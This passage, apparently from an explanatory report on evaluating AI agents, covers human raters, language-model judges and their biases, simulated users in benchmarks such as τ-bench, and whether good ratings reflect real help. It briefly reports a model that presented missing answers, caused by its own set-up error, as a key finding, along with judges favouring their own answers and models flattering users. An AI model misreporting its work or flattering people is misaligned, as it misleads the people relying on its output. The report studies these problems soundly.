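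Universities often require an ethics board to approve research involving people, which adds paperwork and waiting. Finch and colleagues did not seek approval because they were not studying the students, but they still had to protect the students' privacy. They warned students that the conversations would become public, suggested that they make up personal details, and read all 400 conversations to check for sensitive information. At three minutes per conversation, this would take 20 hours.

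Delay can make the results less useful. Finch and colleagues gave students two weeks to hold their conversations, and then needed time to find and train raters. A shop that changes its agent every week could get results for a version it no longer uses.

### Savings that damage the result

Paying the $8 minimum instead of $16 would save the shop $2,000 on its main group of participants, but it could make the data worse. Prolific cites a controlled study in which higher pay reduced drop-out and improved data quality, while extra instructions and warnings made no measurable difference. Prolific has an interest in this conclusion because its fee is a percentage of pay. Huynh and colleagues found the wider evidence mixed, with some studies showing better data at higher pay and others showing no change. Low pay is still risky for a half-hour task because the people willing to accept it may differ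 from the shop's customers.

Having fewer people make more comparisons each saves less than it seems to. Suppose instructions take five minutes of each half-hour session, and the shop asks each participant to compare the agents five times instead of once. This cuts the paid time per comparison by about 13%. But if the correlation between one person's verdicts is 0.1, the shop needs 40% more comparisons for the same precision.

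Stopping early to save money also raises the risk of a false result. If the shop tests the results after each fifth of the data and stops as soon as they are significant, it will find a difference between two equally good agents about 14% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. It can test early only if it has planned to do so and uses a stricter threshold for each test.

Judging less of each answer is often a better way to save money than testing fewer situations. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a competition between systems that answer questions and cite their sources. Each sentence could cite up to 20 passages, and the organisers could not afford to have people check them all. Raters checked only the first passage cited for each sentence, which let the organisers cover more topics. However, a system could have cited irrelevant passages after the first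 without lowering its score.

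## Can a language model replace the rater?

Using a language model instead of paid raters would save much more. Finch and colleagues put the cost of rating 400 whole conversations at $374. If a model used 3,000 tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill) per conversation, at an assumed $5 per million tokens, rating all 400 would cost $6. But people would still have to hold the conversations, which accounted for almost three-quarters of the study's total cost of about $1,450, and someone would have to check that the model's ratings were good enough.

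### How a judge works

A language-model judge is usually a general-purpose model given a prompt that describes the task, provides a rubric (a list of criteria), includes the conversation and specifies the form of the verdict. Ana's shop might write in the rubric that a return passes only if the agent correctly told the customer where the refund would go. The shop would also have to include its own records in the prompt, because a judge given only the transcript would miss the mistake, as Ana did. *FairJudge* (2026) also lists models trained specifically as judges, some of which accept a new rubric for each task.

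The judge can score one conversation or choose between two. Comparing every pair of systems takes many more judgments, so evaluators often compare each system with one fixed opponent. Twenty systems then need 20 sets of comparisons instead of 190. Verga and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, describe one such test, in which GPT-4 compared each system's answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with answers from another version of GPT-4. The results tracked the votes of Arena's visitors better than other common automated benchmarks did.

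The prompt can ask the judge to choose between two replies immediately or to complete other steps first. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested both kinds, including a prompt that has the judge write its own answer before it analyses the replies. Writing an answer first should help with questions that have a right answer, provided the judge can find it.

Judges may favour whichever reply comes first, so evaluators usually run each comparison twice with the order swapped. Suppose a judge compares agents A and B on 100 returns. It picks A 70 times when A comes first and 50 times when A comes second. Averaging the two gives A 60% and cancels the advantage of going first, but the verdict changed with the order on at least 20 of the returns. Many evaluators count a pair with conflicting verdicts as a tie.

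### Eighty per cent agreement

The usual justification for language-model judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), which compared models' verdicts with those of 58 experts on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, and with public votes on Chatbot Arena. Strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. On MT-Bench's first turns, excluding ties, GPT-4 matched people's choices 85% of the time, slightly more often than people matched each other.

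This important result does not settle whether a model can replace a rater. It covers one set of prompts and models from 2023. Those models' answers often differed a lot in quality, and agreement is easier when one answer is clearly worse.

It is also weak evidence of how well a judge does on questions that it finds hard itself. *JudgeBench* used pairs of replies, one objectively correct and one incorrect. A GPT-4o judge that wrote its own answer first chose the correct reply in 57% of 350 pairs. Its accuracy was 75% on mathematics but only 51% on knowledge questions. GPT-4o is long out of date, and current judges can solve far harder problems, but so can the systems they judge.

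A language model judge's rate of agreement with the majority of raters should be compared with how often a single person matches the majority of the other raters on the same task. People don't always match the majority either, so a rate of 70% could be poor for checking refunds and excellent for rating warmth.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned this comparison into a procedure. At least three people and the model judge the same sample of 50 to 100 items. The evaluator leaves out each person in turn and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees more with the other people.

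Suppose three raters, Ben, Carla and Dev, mark 100 of the shop's conversations as pass or fail. Ben marks Ana's conversation as a pass, while Carla, Dev and the model mark it as a fail. When Ben is left out, the model's mark matches both Carla's and Dev's, while Ben's matches neither, so the model is closer to them. When Carla is left out, Ben and Dev disagree, and Carla and the model tie because both match only Dev.

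For each person left out, let *f* be the share of items on which the model did at least as well as that person, and *h* the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. A tie counts towards both. The model beats the person if

h − f < ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε (epsilon) reflects the fact that a model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Here are some invented results for the shop, with an allowance of 0.1.

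| Rater left out | Model closer | Rater closer | Tied | h − f | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 12 | 8 | 80 | −0.04 | 0.001 |
| Carla | 9 | 8 | 83 | −0.01 | 0.005 |
| Dev | 2 | 8 | 90 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The third column is the same for everyone because, with pass-or-fail marks, a left-out rater can be closer than the model to the other two raters only when all three people agree and the model differs. After a correction for running three tests, the model still beats Ben and Carla but not Dev. The model must beat at least half of the raters to pass the whole test, so it passes with two out of three.

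This result depends on the allowance. The model would beat nobody without one, but with the 0.2 meant for experts it would beat all three raters, including Dev, who did better than the model. That is defensible as a judgment about value for money, but it makes the test most lenient where people are most expensive, which is often where mistakes matter most. Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the model to beat more than half of the raters when the stakes are high. An evaluator could also use a smaller allowance.

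Even a judge that passes can misrank two agents, because the eight conversations where it contradicted all three raters might all have come from the same agent. The shop would still need to correct each agent's score with human judgements, as in prediction-powered inference.

At Finch's rates, having three people rate 100 conversations would cost about $280. For a single evaluation of 400 conversations, that cost would cancel most of the saving. The judge is much cheaper than people only if the shop can use it many times before it needs checking again.

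### Where judges pass

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of human judgements. With the basic prompt, all the GPT and Gemini models passed on both labelling climate articles and identifying opinions in restaurant reviews. On the reviews, GPT-4o beat nine of the ten crowdworkers. Both tasks require careful reading, but the text contains most of what the reader needs.

The results on conversations were mixed. None of the six models passed on MT-Bench's data, even with the allowance for experts. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time, so a simple comparison of percentages would have made it look like an adequate replacement. But the two percentages measure different things, and passing the test requires evidence from a separate comparison with each expert. Failing does not prove that the model was worse,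 because each MT-Bench item had only about two expert judgements, and leaving out one expert often left only one other to compare with.

In another dataset, four experts assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. GPT-4o beat three of the experts. But when the researchers broke the task into ten qualities, every model passed on sensitivity and failed on four others, which often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. A model can therefore pass overall and still judge some qualities badly.

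Changing the prompt sometimes made a large difference. On ratings of summaries, GPT-4o-mini beat none of the experts with the basic prompt. When the researchers added four examples with the experts' verdicts, it beat 77% of the experts on average across repeated samples. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases, and combining the verdicts of several models did no better than giving one model good examples.

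In a follow-up, *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested newer models more widely. The original procedure requires the same people to judge every item, but crowdworkers often judge a few and leave. The new version therefore draws a panel of at least three human judgements for each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and compares the level of agreement within the mixed panel to that within the all-human panel.

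By default, a mixed panel of two people and the model may have up to 10% more disagreement than a panel of three people. If the three people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so replacing one of them with the model may lower alpha by up to 0.04. The model passes if the increase in disagreement stays within the limit in at least 95% of random resamples of the data. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the model, so it could disagree with people about 15% more than they disagree with each other and still be within the limit.

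Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, though not every model on every dataset. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 35%. With the best of five prompts for each case, they passed in 95, or 47%. Some of that increase may be luck, since picking the best of five results tends to overstate how good the chosen prompt is. A team that tries several prompts should choose one using some of its human judgements and run the test on the rest.

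The best evidence for model judges is that agreement rose in many of the cases where they passed. The model's verdicts were closer to the human consensus than a typical person's were. Someone who rates 200 conversations gets tired and may forget the guidelines, but a model does not. Regardless of price, such a model is better than another human rater when an evaluator needs one good verdict per conversation.

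Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass the test while disagreeing with a minority of raters. If most of the shop's raters are English and a few are Polish, a judge that misreads Polish customers could still do well on average. They propose running the test separately for each group. They also advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2, because the raters then share too little judgement for a model to preserve.

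### Order, length and a model's own work

Zheng and colleagues also measured three biases. To test whether the order of the answers mattered, they had judges compare pairs of similar answers by the same model, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of the pairs, and most of the other verdicts favoured the first answer. Some inconsistency was to be expected because the answers were close in quality, but a fair judge would have favoured the second answer as often as the first.

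To test whether models prefer longer answers, the researchers took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded version 21 times out of 23, and GPT-4 preferred it twice. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about ten percentage points higher than people did, and Claude gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher. The researchers thought they had too little data to be sure that the models favoured their own answers.

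These figures are not reliable evidence about the judges of late 2026, but anyone can repeat the tests on a current model. Swapping the order of the replies requires one extra verdict per pair. Padding a reply without adding information shows whether the judge rewards length itself. Counting how often the longer reply wins would not show this, because people like longer replies too, as Smith's raters did.

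Favouritism is harder to measure because a model's own answer may be the better one, so the evaluator needs human verdicts on the same pairs. If people choose agent A half the time and a judge built on the same model as A chooses it 58% of the time, the excess is eight points. If a second judge, built on a different company's model, also chooses A 58% of the time, the cause is more likely to be something both judges favour, such as A's confident tone, than favouritism.

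Verga and colleagues propose a panel of judges from different model families, so that the result doesn't depend on a single model's preferences. This should reduce favouritism, but it can't remove a bias that all the models share.

Newer judges can also rate whole conversations too generously. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.1's ratings of customer-service agents with those of the people who had used them. The model's ratings were too high by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% for how human the agent seemed. Subtracting the same constant from every rating would not fix this, since the error depends on the question. The mismatch also shows a limit of the replacement tests. Calderon's procedure can show that a model is as good as another outside reader, but an outside reader may not know how the conversation felt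 to the person in it.

### Judging work that takes hours

Agents now produce reports, designs and working software, which take much more checking than a chat transcript. In OpenAI's GDPval test of professional tasks, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. That is strong evidence for using a model in routine comparisons, though at either level of agreement, a judgment on a single piece of work could easily be wrong.

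Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded models' work by hand. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks drawn from the group's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The graders used the criteria that apply to employees, and 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65%, and that any of the work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

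One of the failures shows why this work is difficult to grade. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge that reads only the conclusions might find the write-up reasonable. To catch the error, a grader has to examine the set-up and realise that the token limit caused the missing answers.

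Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports the next round, from November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two ranked highest on Epoch's index of automated benchmarks. A high rank on the index therefore did not mean that a model's work would be acceptable. The index combines benchmark scores and is not a language-model judge, so this result does not directly test such judges.

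Epoch's evaluation has few tasks, and its own employees set both the tasks and the standard. Its experience still suggests that it is sensible for people to check a model's work on a task before handing that task over. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step, but it relied on the model's charts only after people had established that they were good enough.

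Other evaluators of long projects also pay people to judge the work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each piece of work with a paid professional's version and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. A model judge would be far cheaper, but the evaluators want to know whether a paying client would accept the work, and a model that misses the same flaws as the agent could accept work that a client would reject.

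## Can a simulated user replace the participant?

A language-model judge replaces only the rater, so people still have to hold the conversations. A simulated user is a language model that takes the person's place in the conversation. If a program can also check the result, the evaluation needs no people.

### A customer with hidden instructions

The best-known test with a simulated user is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for the cheapest versions.

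1. The customer model receives a written instruction that the agent never sees. It gives Mei's name and postcode, what she wants, and which request matters more if the shop can grant only one.
2. The agent receives the shop's policy and a set of tools, which are functions for looking up and changing orders.
3. The two models exchange messages. The customer model sees what the agent writes but not what it looks up, and ends the conversation with a stop signal.
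4. A program compares the shop's database with the only correct final state, and searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed.

Mei's conversation passes only if the agent returned the bottle, refunded the right card, changed nothing else and told her two amounts of money. The same check would have caught the mistake in Ana's chat, because the payment method is part of the return.

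Checking the outcome doesn't require anyone's opinion, but someone has to write each instruction so that only one outcome is right. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with one agent and reviewed the tasks it rarely or never completed. They still traced four of the 40 failed conversations they read to typos or ambiguity in the instructions. The check can also pass a poor conversation, such as one where the agent processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

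Simulation makes it easy to repeat a task, which is awkward with people because they remember the first attempt. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimated chance of it succeeding k times in a row is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials has an estimated 75% chance of succeeding once, but only a 21% (15/70) chance of succeeding four times in a row. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single trial, but its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row was below 25%.

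Later benchmarks kept the design. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), a successor called τ²-bench also lets the customer use tools, as in technical support. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers more kinds of service and still uses no human participants.

### The same agent with different customers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent's success rate depends on the model that plays the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, with two other models in between. The researchers ran each model only three times, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and the newer models may have seen the tasks in training. But a shop that upgraded its simulated customer between two tests could easily mistake a gap of this size for an improvement in its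 agent.

The researchers then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. In earlier runs with the simulated customer, the agent had completed the hardest tasks in none of five attempts and the easiest in all five. With American participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with an average of 50% with the simulated customer on the same 18 tasks. The 67% to 76% range is not comparable because it covers the full set of tasks.

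The two averages are close, but averages can hide errors in opposite directions. The researchers therefore calculated a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. Suppose half of the shop's test returns are hard and half are easy. With simulated customers, the agent completes 30% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones. With people, it completes 45% of the hard ones and 75% of the easy ones. Both averages are 60%, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 15 = 15 points.

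The figure for the American participants was 15.1 points. With human participants, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, but only 39.0% of those it had completed in three of five simulated runs.

Even a perfect simulator would have shown some error, because the researchers chose the tasks by their simulated results. A task that fails five times may well succeed on the sixth attempt. If all true success rates were equally common, we would expect about 14% success after five failures and 86% after five successes, which alone would produce a calibration error of about nine points. This would not explain the 39.0% success rate at the level where we would expect about 57%, but that level had only three tasks.

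It also would not explain differences between groups of people, who all drew from the same 18 tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points respectively. The difference in success remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. The gap was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 of the African American English speakers were that old. Among young adults, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant. A shop that tested its agent with a single simulated customer could not tell that the agent served one group worse.

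The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the human ones, while the user was at fault in 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the human ones. They attribute the difference to the ambiguity and misunderstanding that people bring to a conversation, which a good agent has to handle. But these people were following a script for pay. Someone who really wants to return a bottle is unlikely to forget to ask, so careless role-play may account for some of the gap, as it did among the human players in the Playhouse.

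### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

In the same project that found GPT-5.1's ratings generous, Zhou and colleagues ran a larger comparison of human and simulated users. Three separate groups of people, 451 in all, and 31 models played the customer in all 165 tasks in τ-bench. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and had a higher success rate with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

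The researchers found four differences in behaviour. The table shows some of them for one simulator, GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers write longer, more courteous messages than real ones, and they give more information. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated customer often supplies a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. The agent then doesn't have to work out what is missing.

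Simulated customers also express too much or too little uncertainty. GPT-4o hedged about requests that its instructions stated plainly, while UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, sounded certain ten times as often as people did. Finally, when a conversation goes badly, simulated customers politely try something else, whereas people complain. The evidence for this difference is weaker, because the researchers counted words and phrases in all messages, not only those that followed a mistake by the agent.

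Zhou and colleagues argue that these habits put the agent in an "easy mode". That is plausible, but they did not change one habit at a time to see which raised the success rate. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate people or users than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following complex instructions, so a lower success rate does not mean the simulated customer is more realistic.

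An index from 0 to 100 averages four behavioural scores, one score for survey ratings and one for calibration. Each behavioural score is twice the smaller rate divided by the sum of the two rates, so GPT-4o's score for politeness is 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or 48%. The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. Outside the GPT family, models that ranked higher on Arena were not reliably better at imitating customers.

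The calibration figures are more encouraging. When one group of people was used to predict the agent's success with another, the error was 8.1 points, which gives a baseline for ordinary variation. GPT-4o's error was 9.6 points and GPT-5.1's was 17.2. Despite its polite messages, GPT-4o was therefore almost as accurate as a second group of people. This suggests that a simulator can give a useful estimate of success even when it doesn't sound like a real user.

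A simulated user can also become less accurate at prediction as it starts to sound more like a person. The researchers rewrote the prompt for GPT-5 mini to correct the habits they had found and tried it on 50 tasks. Some habits moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues had more success when they told simulated customers to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the worst-represented groups. Anyone who changes the prompt has to compare the results with people's again.

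### When the customer and the database disagree

A simulated user can also fill in the survey at the end. GPT-5.1 overrated the experience, including how willing the customer would be to use the agent again, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

People also disagreed with the database check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. If both figures treat partial success the same way, people were about as likely to call a conversation successful when it failed the check as when it passed.

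This does not show that the check was wrong, since Ana would also have called her failed return a success. But the check is probably partly to blame, because it accepts only one final state when a customer might be happy with another. Later audits found faults in some τ-bench tasks. The agent can also pass by correctly refusing a request the policy did not allow, which the customer may not regard as a success. The shop needs both measures, and it should read the conversations where they conflict.

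### Building the simulated user from a real one

The most favourable results come from simulators that imitate particular people. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 crowdworkers and nine assistants. The workers got help with a maths problem or with writing a document, such as an email or a story, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

For each conversation, a model wrote a profile of the person, covering what they knew or wanted and how they wrote. GPT-4o then played that person with the same assistant, and GPT-4o in a separate role rated the result. The rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents without profiles, and 0.77 and 0.70 with the best profiles. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $6.50 for a human one.

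These correlations compare averages for 27 groups of conversations, such as one assistant on maths problems of one difficulty, so they are weak evidence about any single conversation. With 27 groups, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.89, and should be wider because the groups share nine assistants. In the document task, people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two weak ones, which are the easiest to rank correctly.

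When GPT-4o rated conversations held by human participants, its ratings correlated with the participants' own at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. When simulated users also replaced the participants, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70. For documents, simulating the user therefore lowered the correlation more than automating the rating did.

Dou and colleagues extracted the profiles from the human conversations, so a new task needs human participants first. The evaluator can then reuse the profiles to test new assistants without recruiting more people, as the researchers did with 18 assistants.

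*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to programming. It used 11,260 recorded sessions between people and coding agents to build 109 tasks that a new agent could attempt from the same starting files. The simulated user knows what the original user asked for and what prompted each request. After each of the new agent's turns, it either sends a message or stays silent, so it does not correct mistakes that the new agent has not made.

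Four raters saw pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. In 312 judgements, they picked the simulated user 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). Guessing would give 50%, so they could not reliably tell the two apart. However, the interval is also consistent with some ability to do so, and it treats the judgements as independent although only four people made them.

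A simulated user that passes as a real one may still react differently. This simulated user cannot see the screen, edit a file or interrupt the agent, so it may miss a misplaced button that a person would notice at once. But counting its corrections gives a measure of effort that a pass rate leaves out. Across seven models, those that solved more tasks needed fewer corrections, with 1.4 per session for the strongest and 2.2 for the weakest.

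### Planting faults to test the tests

All these projects came with ways to score a simulator, and developers may take a high score as permission to rely on it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, checked whether such scores fall when a simulator is plainly defective. The team, from UCLA and Arena, replayed recorded sessions in which people had used agents to make things such as web apps and logos. Each session had a normal replay and others in which the researchers had planted one of ten faults:

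- favouring one agent
- remaining dissatisfied whatever the agent does
- approving broken work
- stopping too early
- revealing every requirement at the start
- pursuing a different goal
- dropping the user's firm requirements
- writing in a different style
- fixing the agent's code for it
- switching language

A set of tests counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its measures reliably scored the faulty replays lower. The sets adapted from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six faults. The set from *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for simulating customers, detected five. The behavioural index from the 451-person study detected none. No set detected when the simulated user favoured one agent, the fault most likely to put the wrong agent first.

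How Lu and colleagues measure realism helps explain the misses. A model checks whether each message fits the profile, goal and knowledge in the simulator's own prompt, so a simulator that follows a bad prompt can score well. A set of replays in which every user approved broken work scored higher on VISTA's measures than a sound set about 99% of the time.

The researchers' tests caught all ten faults, but the researchers also chose those faults, and the other four sets of tests were built for different settings. Arena, which all eight authors list as an affiliation, also has a commercial interest. It sells evaluations that draw on real visitors, so it gains if developers come to distrust simulated visitors or adopt its tests. The other sets' misses are still informative, because other researchers can plant the same faults and see whether the scores change.

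The new tests are far from a dependable filter. At a threshold that let through 5% of replays in which the user's goal, requirements, style, language or role had changed, the best measure kept only 10% of the sound replays. The measures of group behaviour also missed simulated users who stopped too early, because the normal simulated users talked for longer than people did and cutting them short made them look more human.

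The team then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none was best on every measure. The one from SimulatorArena came closest to real users' ranking of nine agents, ordering about 30 of the 36 pairs the same way. One built on Claude Sonnet 5 matched users on about 26 pairs, though with only nine agents, a few close pairs could account for the difference. The Sonnet simulator was more faithful than SimulatorArena's to how people behave, both as a group and individually. One built on GPT-5.6 Terra was the most faithful to individual users' goals, requirements and style, but less faithful than SimulatorArena's to how users behave as a group.

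In one example of how a ranking goes wrong, a user had asked for a video channel with a logo and a banner. One agent produced both images, while the other supplied only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

### Simulated users who cook

When the assistant is a grounded agent, the simulated user may have to act as well as talk. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user cooks, does housework or changes phone settings in a simulated environment while the assistant watches and gives advice. The software makes the user commit planned mistakes, such as skipping a step, to test whether the assistant notices. The simulated users also vary in skill, speed, trust in AI and tolerance of interruptions.

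In a check on the cooking tasks, 45 people each worked with three unnamed assistants and ranked them. The automatic measure of interaction quality ordered pairs of assistants the same way as the participant 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This is better evidence for the automatic measure than for the simulated user. Simulated users closely matched people in how requests for guidance varied with tolerance of interruptions (0.98, where 1 is a perfect match) and in how disagreement varied with trust (0.88). They scored only 0.05 for how often they spoke, because they talked to the assistant far more than people did. An assistant that waits for questions may therefore do better in this test than in a real kitchen.

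Simulation is useful here because the experiment would be hard to run with people. The researchers ran the same scenarios with a short fixed delay before each reply and then with each assistant's real delay. Gemini 4 Argon's success rate on the cooking tasks fell from 60.9% to 33.1% because its warnings often arrived after the mistake. Muse Glimmer, a weaker model whose result hardly changed, moved into first place. Real users would vary in how they react to the delay, but the direction of the effect does not depend on their reactions.

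### What to simulate and what to leave to people

Simulated users are best for finding faults and repeating tests. If the shop's agent sends a refund to the wrong place after an ordinary request, the fault is real whether a person or a simulator typed the request. Simulated users also suit questions about the agent alone, such as whether it gives the same result eight times in a row or whether last week's change broke something. But passing a simulated test shows only that the agent can handle customers who volunteer their order numbers and never lose patience.

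Simulation can distinguish agents that perform very differently. The evidence does not support using it alone to choose between two close competitors, to predict success rates or satisfaction among real customers, or to show that an agent serves different groups equally well. Tuning an agent against a simulated user is especially risky, because if the simulated user always volunteers the necessary details, the agent may stop asking for them.

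Zhou and colleagues recommend running simulations on a broad set of tasks, then having people complete a smaller set that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. The evaluator should report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stay the same with human participants. Seshadri and colleagues add that several models should be used to simulate the customer, and that the human participants should come from varied backgrounds.

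Ana's shop could try 20 versions of its agent on 500 scenarios each. At 10 cents per conversation, the simulated customers would cost $1,000, plus the cost of running the agents. The shop could then run the $5,650 comparison with people on the best two. Including a version that did well with one simulating model and badly with another would be sensible, because that version may be the best agent despite its mixed results.

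If the shop also wants a success rate, it can have people attempt a random sample of the simulated scenarios and use prediction-powered inference to correct the simulated rate, as it would correct a judge's. This may not save many human conversations, because simulated and human results would have to match scenario by scenario, and even two people often get different results. In SimulatorArena, 34 pairs of people took the same maths problem to the same assistant, and in 35% of pairs only one person got the right answer. The correction also applies only to people like those who took part. If few of them spoke African American English, the shop would still not know how well its agent serves customers who do.

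## Do good ratings mean the system helps people?

A simulated customer that imitated Ana perfectly would also give the shop's agent 4 out of 5 and be wrong about the £40. Making a simulator or judge imitate people more closely doesn't help when the people are mistaken. An evaluation can record what people say they like, what they do, and how they fare afterwards.

In Ana's case, the three differ within a week. She liked the chat. She then posted the kettle, bought another one and did not contact the shop again, so a shop that counts repeat contacts would also record a success. But no money reached her card. Another customer might complain in the survey that the agent made him confirm his card twice, even though every refund arrives on time. He uses the agent again the next month because the shop offers no other way to return things.

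Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people who resembled the UK population, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Some participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while others had a casual conversation. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being straight after the chat and again two weeks later. At the second check, 75% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, as did 60% when the problem was serious and the recommendation high-stakes. However, their well-being did not differ significantly from that of the people who had only chatted. A developer who counted only how often people took the advice would therefore have judged the system a success. The trial has limits, since participants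 may have exaggerated how closely they followed the advice, and two weeks is too short for the benefits of a career change to appear.

### Confidence and flattery

Raters tend to trust confident wording. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), an early study of the problem, compared model outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and annotators preferred the more assertive ones. Their overall scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to false statements and inconsistencies. Asking annotators about errors directly did not solve the problem, because assertiveness distorted those judgements too. The models in the study are obsolete, but Ana's agent was also assertive when it told her that £40 would reach her card. An agent that offered to check first might have seemed less competent.

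Raters also reward sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

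Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it for eight rounds with a model set up either to take their side or not. On seven-point scales, people who got the flattering version felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Flattery raised their ratings even though they had taken part in the conversation themselves and were discussing a real problem of their own.

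The experiment measured participants' intentions and did not check who later apologised. The researchers also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. But they assigned participants to models at random, so the facts of the conflicts cannot explain why one group ended up more certain.

Raters miss other errors because they lack the knowledge to spot them, as in the crossword experiment with GPT-3-era models and the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. But people do notice some mistakes. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) let students dispute the answers to practice problems that AI tutors had written for the GRE, an American exam for graduate admissions. Students disputed about 11% of GPT-5.4 mini's answers in the mathematical section. They tended to raise fewer disputes about models whose problems expert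 tutors preferred (a rank correlation of 0.71). However, some disputed answers may have been right, and the count excludes wrong answers that students believed.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

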